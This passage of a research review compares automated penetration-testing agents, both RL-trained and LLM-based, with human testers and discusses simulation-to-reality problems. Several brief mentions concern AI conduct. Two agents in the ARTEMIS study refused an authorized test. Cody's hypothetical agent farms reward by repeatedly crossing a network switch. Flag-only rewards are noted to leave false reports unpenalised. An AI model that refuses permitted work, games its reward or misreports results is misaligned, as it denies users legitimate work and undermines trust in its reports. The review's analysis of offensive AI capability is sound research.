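Researchers usually compare a trained attacker with a planner, a fixed rule or another program, but network owners are more likely to want a comparison with the tester they would otherwise hire. Two teams with members at City, University of London, made early claims about how trained attackers compare with people. Ghanem and Chen (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Network Penetration Testing*, built a system that plans tests as a POMDP and reuses the results of earlier tests. Pozdniakov, Alonso and colleagues (2020), in *Smart Security Audit*, trained an agent to attack one machine at a time. Between them, the teams claim five advantages over people, but neither recruited a human tester.

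| Claimed advantage | What the researchers measured | Basis for the comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The program's own time | An author's estimate (Ghanem and Chen); argument only (Pozdniakov and colleagues) |
| Lower cost | Nothing | Argument only |
| Repeatability | Time saved when retesting a network (Ghanem and Chen) | Argument only |
| Coverage | Number of attack paths tried (Ghanem and Chen, in later work) | An author's estimate |
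| Less reliance on scarce experts | Nothing | Argument only, and both programs still need experts |

### Ghanem and Chen's system

The system works alongside a standard penetration testing framework, which launches the exploits. Scripts turn information about the machines, their connections and their defences into a POMDP. An existing solver computes a policy, more scripts translate the policy into attack paths, and the framework tries them. In the early stages, a human expert supervises the process, sets the rewards and decides which results to store. When the system tests the same network again, it uses the stored results to form its starting belief, which is one answer to Hoffmann's question of where that belief should come from.

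The system, which Ghanem and Chen call reinforcement learning, is closer to a planner whose model improves with experience, because its solver needs the transition probabilities in advance. Ghanem and Chen took these probabilities from past tests and public vulnerability databases.

Researchers tested a reinforcement learning system on networks of 2 to 100 machines and measured how long a comprehensive test took. They estimated the human time from one author's experience as a penetration testing consultant. By this estimate, the system was faster than a human on small networks, fell short on medium ones and slowed down sharply on large ones. The abstract makes a much bolder claim, that the results support the hypothesis that reinforcement learning can take testing beyond the capabilities of "any human PT expert" in time, coverage, accuracy and reliability.

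Ghanem and Chen also say that the system covered at least twice as many attack paths as a human would, but they leave detailed measurement of coverage to future work. On a network of ten machines, the system found two attack paths that they say an average expert would easily miss, though they did not test this by giving the network to an expert.

Ghanem, Chen and Nepomuceno (2022), in *Hierarchical reinforcement learning for efficient and effective automated penetration testing*, extended the system to 200 virtual machines. They divide the network into clusters of machines with similar protection, solve a small POMDP for each cluster, and then solve another for a network made up of a representative machine from each cluster. For 200 machines, this cut the solving time from 19.5 days to 3.9, and to 1.2 days when the solver started from the results of an earlier test.

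They report that the system performs twice as well as a certified human tester on a network of 200 machines, and five to six times as well as a tool that blindly tries everything. They also say that on networks of fewer than 100 machines, a human would take about as long but cover far fewer attack paths. The paper does not explain where the human figures come from, but Ghanem (2022) does in *Towards an efficient automation of network penetration testing using model-based reinforcement learning*, a doctoral thesis on the same system. Ghanem counted the valid attack paths for the two automated methods but "only estimated" them for the human, again from experience, so the factor of two depends on that estimate.

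The measures also have problems. An attack path counts as valid whether the attack succeeds or fails, because a failed attack confirms that a machine is secure against it. This rewards trying many attacks, and the blind tool came first on coverage. To compare the methods more fully, Ghanem calculates an "exploitation ratio", which divides the number of valid paths by a congestion factor and adjusts for the size of the network and the numbers of vulnerabilities and exploits. Those adjustments are the same for every method on a given network, so the human's ratio can differ from the program's only because of the estimated number of valid paths and the congestion factor. Ghanem set the congestion factor at 1 for the human and between 2 and 5 for the automated methods.

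Ghanem estimates that a human tester generates less network traffic than an automated system and is therefore harder to detect. Ghanem and colleagues also concede that dividing the network into clusters may cause the system to miss some complex attacks that a human attacker would use.

The claim about retesting has the best support. Ghanem and colleagues changed the configurations of 10%, 30%, 50% or 75% of the machines and ran the system again. For networks of 100 to 200 machines, starting from the earlier results nearly halved the time, with the best results when 10% or 30% of the machines had changed. But this compares the system with itself. Ghanem points out that human testers also use the reports of previous tests, and nobody measured how much time that saves them. A smaller problem is that the paper and the thesis give identical average solving times and standard deviations for 200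 machines, but the paper reports five runs and the thesis three.

### An agent for a single machine

Pozdniakov and colleagues used Q-learning to attack a deliberately vulnerable virtual machine with an outdated operating system. Their basic model has 19 states and 13 actions, nine of them checks and four attacks. A helper program on the target reports to the agent whether an exploit has worked and restarts services if necessary. Installing the program requires administrator rights, which makes the agent harder to misuse, but the program also gives the agent feedback that an outside tester would not have.

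The reward is higher for exploits with a good reliability rating and lower for those that could harm the target. After 1,000 practice attacks, the agent had learned to check the operating system, gain ordinary access with one exploit and then use another to gain full control. It chose this sequence over a single exploit that gave full control at once but was more likely to disrupt the machine.

They report that learning took 15 to 20 seconds with a table and one to two minutes with neural networks. These figures probably exclude the time spent running the attacks. At the speed Schwartz measured for exploits between virtual machines, 1,000 attacks with only one exploit each would take most of an hour.

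In further experiments, the neural network version used what it had learned on one machine to break into another it had not attacked before. When the researchers changed the second machine so that the learned attack no longer worked, the agent found a new one. The paper mentions a network of more than 80 virtual machines but reports results for only these two targets.

Pozdniakov and colleagues did not compare their agent with a human baseline. They argue that automation overcomes human limits on speed and scale, and that the agent would relieve testers of routine work. They do not claim that it could replace testers, since people would still have to adjust the learning method, interpret the results and handle the legal and ethical questions.

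### What a fair comparison needs

The agent and the human testers should attack the same target, preferably one that wasn't built for the comparison. If researchers plant the weaknesses and also write the agent's list of exploits, they have already decided that the agent can succeed. The comparison should also include several human testers, because they vary so much that one expert's performance is a poor baseline, and one expert's estimate is even worse.

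Comparing the time taken by people and agents is difficult because a person can start work on a new network immediately, while an agent may first need days of training or solving. If the agent has to repeat this for every network, all of that time counts towards each test, but if it trains once and then tests hundreds of networks, only a small share does.

Training can also give an agent unfair prior knowledge. Schwartz's agents, for example, practised repeatedly on the same network they were then tested on. A person with that much practice would not need to scan the network either. The agent should therefore face a network that is new to it, as in the experiments by Simon and colleagues, or the human should receive the same information. The agent and the human should also have the same tools and access, since an agent with a helper program on the target is solving an easier problem than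 a tester without one.

The scoring should give credit for unexpected findings. Most trained agents choose from a fixed list of actions, so they can only find weaknesses that someone has already described. One of the main reasons to hire a person is to find weaknesses that nobody has described, and a score that counts only weaknesses on a prepared list doesn't measure that.

A comparison should penalise false alarms, because someone has to check every report. Suppose one tester submits 10 findings, all correct, and another submits 20, of which half are correct. Both have found 10 weaknesses, but the second has given the network's owner twice as much to check. A research team can measure false positives by having the owner check each finding, although Ghanem says that they cannot be measured in penetration testing. The comparison should also penalise damage. A crashed service doesn't affect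 the score in a simulator unless the designer includes a penalty for it, but on a working network the harm may outweigh the value of the finding.

### Ten professionals and a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to these conditions. The target was the computer science network of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks. Ten professionals each received $2,000 and a student's access rights. They had up to ten hours of active work, spread over four days.

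The AI agents were all built on language models. Lin and colleagues tested six existing agents and their own system, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, one model supervises the test and assigns tasks to others, with up to eight working at once. A separate component tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version of ARTEMIS used only OpenAI's GPT-5, and the other used a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

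The score for each valid finding has a part for technical complexity, $C$, and a part for severity, $W$, which runs from 1 for minor information to 8 for a critical weakness. If $D$ is the difficulty of detecting the weakness and $E$ the difficulty of exploiting it, the complexity part is

$$C = \begin{cases} D + E & \text{if the tester exploited the weakness} \\ D - 0.2\,E & \text{if the tester only verified it.} \end{cases}$$

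For example, a critical weakness with $D = 2$ and $E = 5$ earns 2 + 5 + 8 = 15 points if the tester exploits it and 2 − 1 + 8 = 9 if not. The table shows seven of the 15 places in the ranking.

| Place | Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best human | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
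| 3 | Second human | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Third human | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring human | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, and the other version beat five. Three of the existing agents found nothing, because two refused the task and one got stuck during reconnaissance.

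The exact order depends on the scoring. The third human had the most severe findings, but the published scores imply that this person exploited at most three of the 13 and lost complexity points for the rest. Lin and colleagues chose to reward technical skill, while ordinary penetration tests prioritize weaknesses that are easy to exploit. The better ARTEMIS version's high place does not come only from this choice, since it would still have come second on severity alone and third on complexity alone.

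ARTEMIS raised far more false alarms than the professionals. Of the professionals' 71 findings, one was wrong and one was a duplicate. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22 findings between them, of which six were wrong and one was a duplicate. In one case, ARTEMIS took a normal response from a web server as proof of a successful login, but the server had sent it back to the login page, as anyone looking at the screen would have noticed immediately.

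Working without a screen also made ARTEMIS miss a critical weakness that eight of the ten professionals found through a graphical interface. It reported minor problems on the same device and moved on. But it found a weakness on an old server that all the humans missed. Their browsers would not load the page, and ARTEMIS did not need a browser. It could also follow up several leads at once, while one of the best human testers noted a promising server and never went back to it.

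To find out why ARTEMIS missed some weaknesses, Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four of them. It found each one at one or more hint levels. They conclude that it has more trouble recognising a weakness than exploiting one.

The paper's abstract compares $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the professional. The ARTEMIS figures cover only the use of the language models, not the time of the researcher who watched the agents throughout or the member of the university's IT staff who monitored the network for problems.

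Lin and colleagues say their sample was too small for statistical tests. The humans' scores ranged from 25 to 111, with an average of 61, so one version of ARTEMIS scored well above the average professional and the other slightly below. Each version appears in the ranking with a single run, so it is hard to tell how much its score would vary. Ten hours is short for a penetration test, which usually takes one to two weeks. People might gain more from extra time, since most of the other agents stopped within two hours. ARTEMIS, however, could keep going for longer.

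The human testers and ARTEMIS did not have quite equal prior knowledge. The best human had done a lot of reconnaissance before the official start. According to an appendix, the researchers designed a second version of ARTEMIS after analysing how one of the professionals had worked, so its design may have benefited from experience of the same network.

The results also support using people and agents together. The ten professionals found 49 different weaknesses between them, and apart from two that most of them found, nearly every weakness was found by only one or two people. A second tester with different habits is therefore likely to find something new, even if that tester would score lower alone.

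### Comparisons in 2026

In the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), only 12% of the assessments compare agents with people. One of these studies compared the success, commands, speed and cost of agents and professional testers in privilege escalation.

*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) compares an agent called CAI with human experts on 54 capture-the-flag challenges. Running the agent cost $109, while the equivalent human labour would have cost $17,218. The paper concludes that the agent matched or exceeded human speed "but not human strategic reasoning". *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, August 2026) reports a similar split on capture-the-flag challenges from the training company Hack The Box. Teams that used AI solved challenges faster, but the top human team solved more of them. The AI teams included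 people, so this result is evidence about AI assistance, not about agents working alone.

Speed on these challenges is an imperfect guide to speed on a real network. Every challenge has a solution, and the flag proves that the solver has found it, so false alarms hardly matter. Lin and colleagues ran the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS on a standard set of challenges. It solved 48.6% of them, compared with 45.9% for a simpler agent with the same model, a difference they attributed to chance. But on the university network, ARTEMIS came seventh and the simpler agent came last.

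The models have also improved greatly since the ARTEMIS study. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest practice network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The 2025 ranking therefore probably understates what current agents could do against the same ten professionals, though nobody has repeated the experiment with these newer agents.

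### Language models and game-trained policies

The agents in the university study were general-purpose language models with instructions and tools. Their success shows that software can compete with professionals on a real network. But they did not learn their policies in a simulated network, play against a trained defender or compute an equilibrium, so these results are not evidence that self-play or other training in a game produces a good penetration tester.

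In the study, ARTEMIS and the professionals could write their own commands, read unfamiliar web pages and follow up weaknesses that no one had listed for them. A policy trained in a simulator such as NASim chooses from a fixed list of scans and exploits, and would need another program to turn the real network into the kind of state it was trained on.

The study also didn't include a defender who tried to stop the attacks, which is the situation game models are built for. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so an attacker trained to expect a response would have had no chance to benefit from that training. The self-play experiments do include a defender, but no people took part in them.

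*AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies, which found that language-model agents lose track of passwords, open sessions and routes through the network between the stages of an attack. The formal models may still help with this weakness, because an MDP or POMDP can keep this information in its state or belief. Chattopadhayay and Halder have paired a language model with a program that tracks such a belief, but they did not compare the pair with professional testers.

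## From simulated networks to real ones

A policy trained in a simulator such as NASim needs other software to carry out its chosen actions on a real network and to translate the results into a form the policy can use. The policy may still do badly because the real network differs from the simulated one in ways that never came up in training. This loss of performance is called the simulation-to-reality gap.

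Training on real machines from the start would avoid the gap between simulated and real networks but would take far too long. *NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) describes training runs of about 41 million simulated actions, which took about 20 hours on two processor cores. At one action per second, the same training on a real network would take more than 15 months.

### Tying the model to the machines

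Cody (2022), in *A Layered Reference Model for Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning and Attack Graphs*, treats the gap as a problem of *grounding*, or tying the symbols in a model to the things they stand for. In the three-machine example of the first section, the state might include the entry "the tester controls the office computer". To ground this entry, a program has to check the real computer and correct the entry when it becomes false. Without grounding, if a user restarts the office computer and the tester loses access, the entry stays true in the model, and the policy keeps trying to attack the database server from a machine the tester no longer controls.

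Cody's reference model has four layers:

1. **The real network**, together with the interface through which programs or people observe it and act on it.
2. **The attack graph.** Software works out which machines can reach each other and builds a graph of possible attack steps.
3. **The MDP.** The modeller adds success probabilities and rewards to the graph, then obstacles such as firewalls, then the abilities of a particular kind of attacker, and finally the task, such as stealing data from one part of the network.
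4. **The learning agent**, which practises in the MDP. A further learning process may train agents to pick up new tasks quickly.

Facts about the network pass up through these layers, and the agent's choices pass back to the network through the interface. Much of what the modeller adds in the third layer doesn't come from the network. Cody accepts that some of this is unavoidable, since no scan can reveal what a particular attacker wants. But the more an agent depends on such additions, the weaker its grounding. Cody points out that researchers rarely report how they translate an agent's choices into real actions.

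The layers form two loops. In the short loop, the agent acts in the MDP and sees the result. In the long loop, the software observes the real network again and rebuilds the graph and the MDP. In Cody's example, the agent acts once a millisecond and the software refreshes the graph every 30 seconds, so the agent can take 30,000 practice actions on each snapshot. That may be fast enough to follow minute-to-minute changes, such as staff connecting from home and disconnecting. If the network changes faster than the software can rebuild the model, the agent always practises on an out-of-date network.

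### The objection to a complete attack graph

Five of the 12 reinforcement learning systems that Cody compares start from a tool that can generate a complete attack graph, which contains every path to a successful attack and nothing else. The agent then searches this graph for a good path. Cody objects that a tester usually needs only a few realistic attacks, such as those that fit a certain kind of adversary. Finding every possible attack is harder than finding those few, and the agent must still pick them out from a large number of paths.

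The graph also takes time to build, which lengthens the long loop. In the oldest kind of attack graph, the work can double with each added machine. In a newer method, the work grows with the square of the number of machines, so 1,000 machines take 100 times as much work as 100. In the fastest method on Cody's list, it grows as $n \log n$, so the same increase takes only 15 times as much. But the faster methods save time partly by leaving out information. In several of them, the nodes are vulnerabilities instead of machines, and the modeller has to add the missing information by hand.

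A complete graph is useful to an owner who wants to close every route, since the owner needs to see them all. The objection is stronger when the graph is used only to train an agent, because once a complete graph and its numbers exist, a planner can often search it without any learning.

Alternatively, the agent can explore a model of the network and discover the attack steps itself, as in NASim. Cody concedes that such an agent may have a lot to learn, including that attack steps have preconditions, and doubts that full network models will scale to large networks either.

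### A fixed set of machines and actions

An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. One built for 30 machines uses separate weights for each position in its input list, so what it learns about the third machine doesn't carry over to the seventh. Janisch and colleagues compared such a network with a size-invariant one, which applies the same small function to every machine, combines the results into a summary of the whole computer network, and uses that summary to score the actions on each machine. This design can handle any number of machines and has about 4,700 weights instead of 77,000.

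Janisch and colleagues trained both kinds of agent on small simulated networks and tested them on larger ones with a different layout, then did the reverse. The two kinds did about equally well on the networks they were trained on, but the size-invariant agent earned more reward on the new ones in both directions. The researchers call this initial evidence.

The new networks still came from the same generator, which simplifies real networks considerably. It configures each machine independently, whereas machines in a real office tend to run the same software. A firewall blocks either all traffic between two subnetworks or none. The agent can't find a password on one machine and use it on another. In the test scenarios, every sensitive machine also runs a particular database service, so an agent can learn to look for that service, which may not help on other networks.

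An agent that handles a varying number of machines can still have a fixed list of actions. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, trained agents with 100, 500 and 1,000 available actions and found that those with more actions learned more slowly. The list has to grow because people keep finding vulnerabilities. *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* concludes that specialised agents with small training networks and short lists of actions cannot perform a complete penetration test.

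Most simulators also end the episode once the agent has taken every sensitive machine, which signals that it has finished. A real tester doesn't know how many sensitive machines there are. In NASimEmu, the agent must decide when to stop, and one scenario contains no sensitive machines, so the best policy there is to give up early. Neither of the two agents could do this, and Janisch and colleagues ended each attack after 20 steps.

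### Known vulnerabilities only

Eight of the 12 systems in Cody's comparison use public severity ratings of vulnerabilities. The ratings let researchers build large models automatically but bias the models towards weaknesses already reported. Adding firewalls and other terrain, as Gangupantulu and colleagues did, changes which routes look difficult but doesn't add missing vulnerabilities.

Experiments on working software have a similar bias. Zhou and colleagues chose 20 vulnerable programs partly because reliable exploits for them existed. This is sensible for an experiment on learning, but it excludes vulnerabilities for which a tester would first have to develop an exploit.

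Skandylas and Asplund's *Automated Penetration Testing* accepts the limit. Their tool, described below, selects and applies known attacks and doesn't try to invent new ones. This seems reasonable for a program that repeats a test often, but the owner should treat the result as a check for known weaknesses, which is less than a human tester might provide.

### Clean observations

Scans in NASim always return accurate results, but real scans sometimes can't distinguish between two versions of a service. NASimEmu doesn't cover this case, although whether an exploit works may depend on the version. Wang and colleagues argue that models should give both attacker and defender incomplete and noisy observations, including missed detections and false alarms.

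Even correct observations can mislead an agent that has learned to rely on irrelevant ones. Two machines with the same vulnerability may have different open ports, operating system versions and web pages. To measure the effect of such differences, Zhou and colleagues made three copies of each of their 20 vulnerable machines, keeping the vulnerability but changing details like these. They trained an agent on the original and tested it on the copies without further learning.

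Two existing methods did badly on the copies. One was PPO, and the other was April, an earlier system for automated penetration testing. Zhou and colleagues' own method, GAP, did much better:

| Training method | Successful attacks on altered copies | Average drop in reward |
|---|---|---|
| April | 14% | 990 |
| PPO | 44% | 624 |
| GAP with 3 invented versions | 83% | 172 |
| GAP with 5 invented versions | 92% | 52 |
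| GAP with 8 invented versions | 91% | 61 |

GAP first trains an agent on the original machine and builds a simulated copy from what the agent finds. A language model then generates versions of the machine with different details, and human experts check that they are plausible. This is *domain randomisation*, a technique from robotics. If training varies enough irrelevant details, the real system may look to the agent like one more variation.

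The last stage is *meta-learning*, which looks for a policy that can adapt quickly. If $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights and $J_i(\phi)$ for its expected reward on version $i$ of the machine, the two steps are

$$\phi_i' = \phi + \alpha \nabla_\phi J_i(\phi), \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi + \beta \nabla_\phi \sum_i J_i(\phi_i').$$

The first is an ordinary learning step on a single version, with step size $\alpha$. The second, with step size $\beta$, changes the starting weights so that the policy does well on every version after such a step. Ordinary training on all the versions would instead adjust the weights so that the policy does well on average without a further step.

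The results are good evidence that an agent trained on one machine learns irrelevant details and that more varied training can largely prevent this. Meta-learning's contribution is less clear, because the published comparison doesn't include an agent given varied training without it. The altered copies differed in the same kinds of detail that the training had varied. Each attack also involved a single machine, so the agent never had to move through a network.

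Zhou and colleagues then gave each agent a machine with a different vulnerability and let it continue learning there. Training took an average of 4,045 seconds for an agent that started from nothing and 2,429 seconds with GAP, a 40% reduction. This helps researchers who train many agents, but it still means 40 minutes of practice attacks on the target, and a tester on a working network can't fail hundreds of times before succeeding.

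The best evidence for whole networks is the experiment by Simon and colleagues described earlier, in which agents trained on four fixed networks failed on new ones, but agents trained on constantly changing networks did not. That experiment took place entirely in simulation. Neither study tested whether a policy works on an unfamiliar network of real machines, which is what a network owner needs.

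### Invented probabilities

The experimenter usually sets the probability that a simulated exploit will work. In the NASimEmu simulator, an exploit works whenever its target runs the right service, but a real service may have a patch or an unusual configuration that stops it. To find out how much such simplifications matter, Janisch and colleagues connected the simulator to an *emulator*, a network of virtual machines that run real operating systems and services. A program translates the agent's choices into real actions and the output back into the simulator's format.

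One agent trained in simulation ran in an emulated network of ten virtual machines, including the attacker's own machine and a router. In 17 steps it moved through the network, took over a sensitive machine and recovered the data. This single run shows that transfer is possible but gives no success rate. The emulated network also followed one of the layouts from training.

Janisch and colleagues noticed that, unlike in the simulator, connections sometimes dropped and exploits sometimes failed for no obvious reason. The agent usually repeated a failed action, because it had no memory and the failure left its observations unchanged. Hoffmann criticised this behaviour in MDPs, but it helped here because the failures were random.

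*PenGym* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains agents with real actions. It keeps NASim's scenarios and rewards but runs each scan and exploit on virtual machines, so nobody has to guess how likely an action is to work. Agents trained this way reached their goal in 7.72 steps on average, compared with 11.95 for agents trained in simulation.

To save time, PenGym stores the result of each action the first time it succeeds and reuses it for the rest of the training. From then on, training is closer to simulation, except that the stored results were measured rather than invented. An exploit that works only half the time would appear completely reliable after its first success. The experiments used a scenario called "tiny", so it is unclear how well the time savings and the improvement would hold up on a large network.

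A later version of PenGym supports more complex scenarios. JAIST, the Japanese institute where Nguyen works, reports in a press release, *Towards a Safe Society 5.0*, that agents trained in PenGym again did better in real networks than agents trained in simulation. The release gives no figures, and the "real networks" were practice networks of the kind used to train security staff.

### Rewards set by hand

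Zhou and colleagues gave their agents 1,000 points for taking over a machine, 100 for useful information and −10 for a wrong action, values they describe as subjective estimates by experts. An agent can therefore make ten mistakes for each useful finding without a net loss of points, though on a monitored network ten mistakes might be enough to end the attack.

Badly chosen rewards can also produce unwanted behaviour. Cody describes a hypothetical agent that earns points for crossing a network switch undetected, and so keeps moving between machines it already controls to cross the switch again. Researchers often try to avoid this by giving a single large reward at the end. Cody doubts this can work for penetration testing, because one final reward can't encode everything that makes an attack a realistic imitation of a particular adversary. On this view, the modeller has to choose detailed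 rewards as part of specifying the test.

Skandylas and Asplund define the goal without points. In their formal model, the state of a test is

$$P = \langle K, C, I \rangle,$$

where $K$ is the set of things the tester is able to do, $C$ the set of system components the tester knows about, and $I$ the set of known interfaces, such as network services. A successful attack adds to $K$, and a scan adds to $C$ or $I$. The usual goal is to reach a state in which no remaining attack or scan would add anything. This also answers the question of when to stop, at least for a tester with a limited list of attacks.

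A *strategy* is defined separately from the test and consists of a memory, a rule for updating it and a rule for choosing the next action. Skandylas and Asplund show that earlier models fit this scheme. With a reinforcement learning agent, for example, the strategy's memory holds the probabilities and rewards. Researchers can therefore change the method of choosing actions without redefining the test.

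Their tool, ADAPT (unrelated to the model of the same name by Lei, Ge and Zhu), tests real software. It repeatedly gathers information, ranks the possible targets and actions, and runs the highest-ranked actions. The ranking is a weighted sum of factors such as how complex an attack is and how long it takes. The goal therefore needs no points, but the choice of actions still depends on numbers that people set by hand.

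Skandylas and Asplund tested ADAPT on a network of virtual machines that their university uses to teach master's students. The network contained 11 hidden flags, and the tool started with no information about the network's layout or vulnerabilities. It captured all 11 flags and gained full control of every machine. Its longest route took 12 actions across two machines.

This is a stronger demonstration on real software than most of the reinforcement learning papers offer, but ADAPT doesn't learn. The researchers also gave it attacks that they knew would be sufficient, because they wanted to test whether it could navigate the network and make decisions. The result shows that a program that already has the right attacks can complete a long attack on a network it hasn't practised on. ADAPT also never repeats a failed attack, so a random failure could make it miss a weakness. The NASimEmu agent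 overcame this kind of failure by trying again.

### Language-model agents

Agents built on language models, which became credible testers in 2025 and 2026, avoid several of these problems. They read scan output as text and write their own commands, so nobody has to fix the number of machines in advance, list the possible actions or build a table of success probabilities. They can also follow up a weakness that is not on any list, as ARTEMIS could on the university network.

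Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train the language model itself. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the model more likely to produce the text that led to success. PPO works on the same principle, but here the actions are pieces of text instead of numbered exploits. Capture-the-flag challenges suit this kind of training too. Schwartz's agents had to discover by trial and error what a scan was useful for, whereas a language model has already learned much about networks from written text.

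Some of the old difficulties return in this new form, and people still have to choose the rewards. If only capturing the flag earns a reward, rewards are still rare. Unless the designer adds a penalty, a model that captures the flag also loses nothing for making false reports or setting off alarms on the way.

Grounding also remains a problem. ARTEMIS mistakenly reported a successful login, which amounts to a false entry in its state. Agents in the review that Markovic describes lose track of passwords and open sessions, which amounts to losing true entries.

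These agents have nonetheless improved greatly in official tests on multi-stage networks. OpenAI's GPT-6 models beat the UK AI Security Institute's hardest practice network, and none of the simulator-trained policies described above has a comparable result.

Success on a practice network may still be a poor predictor of which agent would do best on a real one. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) argues that existing tests reward agents for reaching a set goal, such as capturing a flag or reproducing a known exploit, and so miss much of the open-ended exploration in a real penetration test. It proposes judging agents by the vulnerabilities they find and validate.

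### The missing defender

The assumption that no defender responds to the attack has changed least. NASimEmu can include a honeypot, a decoy machine that attackers should avoid, by giving it a negative reward, but it can't include a defender who adapts. Zhou and colleagues left honeypots out of their experiments. In ADAPT's formal model, only the tester's attacks and scans change the state, and the tester's abilities can only grow, so the model as written can't represent a defender who takes access away.

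A network can change even without a defender. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning-Based Penetration Testing Methodologies* (Chen, 2025), a review of about 30 papers, lists adapting to such changes among the main unsolved problems. Wang and colleagues mention employees who take their computers home, devices that fail and defenders who deliberately rearrange the network. The model needs a second player only if a defender responds to the tester.

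Wang and colleagues' own framework, AutoPT-Sim, has room for all three. It describes how the state changes from one step to the next as

$$S(t_{k+1}) = f\bigl[S(t_k),\, A(t_k),\, W(t_k),\, t_k\bigr].$$

Here $S$ combines the states of the network, the attacker and the defender, $A$ contains both players' actions, and $W$ represents chance events such as hardware failures and user errors. The equation shows what a full simulation should include, but specifying $f$ still requires working out how a particular network and its defenders would react. Organisations rarely publish the data needed for this because of security and privacy concerns. Wang and colleagues have released a program that generates artificial networks as a partial substitute.

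In some simulators, such as Stratosphere IPS's *NetSecGame*, defenders can also learn, for instance to monitor traffic, detect unusual behaviour and block attackers. NetSecGame is fast enough for millions of training steps because it simulates the network instead of running virtual machines. Policies trained in it would therefore have to overcome the same gap between simulation and real networks as those from NASim.

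Most researchers have made either the machines or the defender realistic, but not both. Agents that attack real or emulated machines, including ARTEMIS, rarely face an adaptive defender, and attackers that train against one usually operate only in a simulator. Hammar's CSLE platform, which uses digital twins, comes closest to combining the two, but its attackers choose from actions that the researchers listed in advance.
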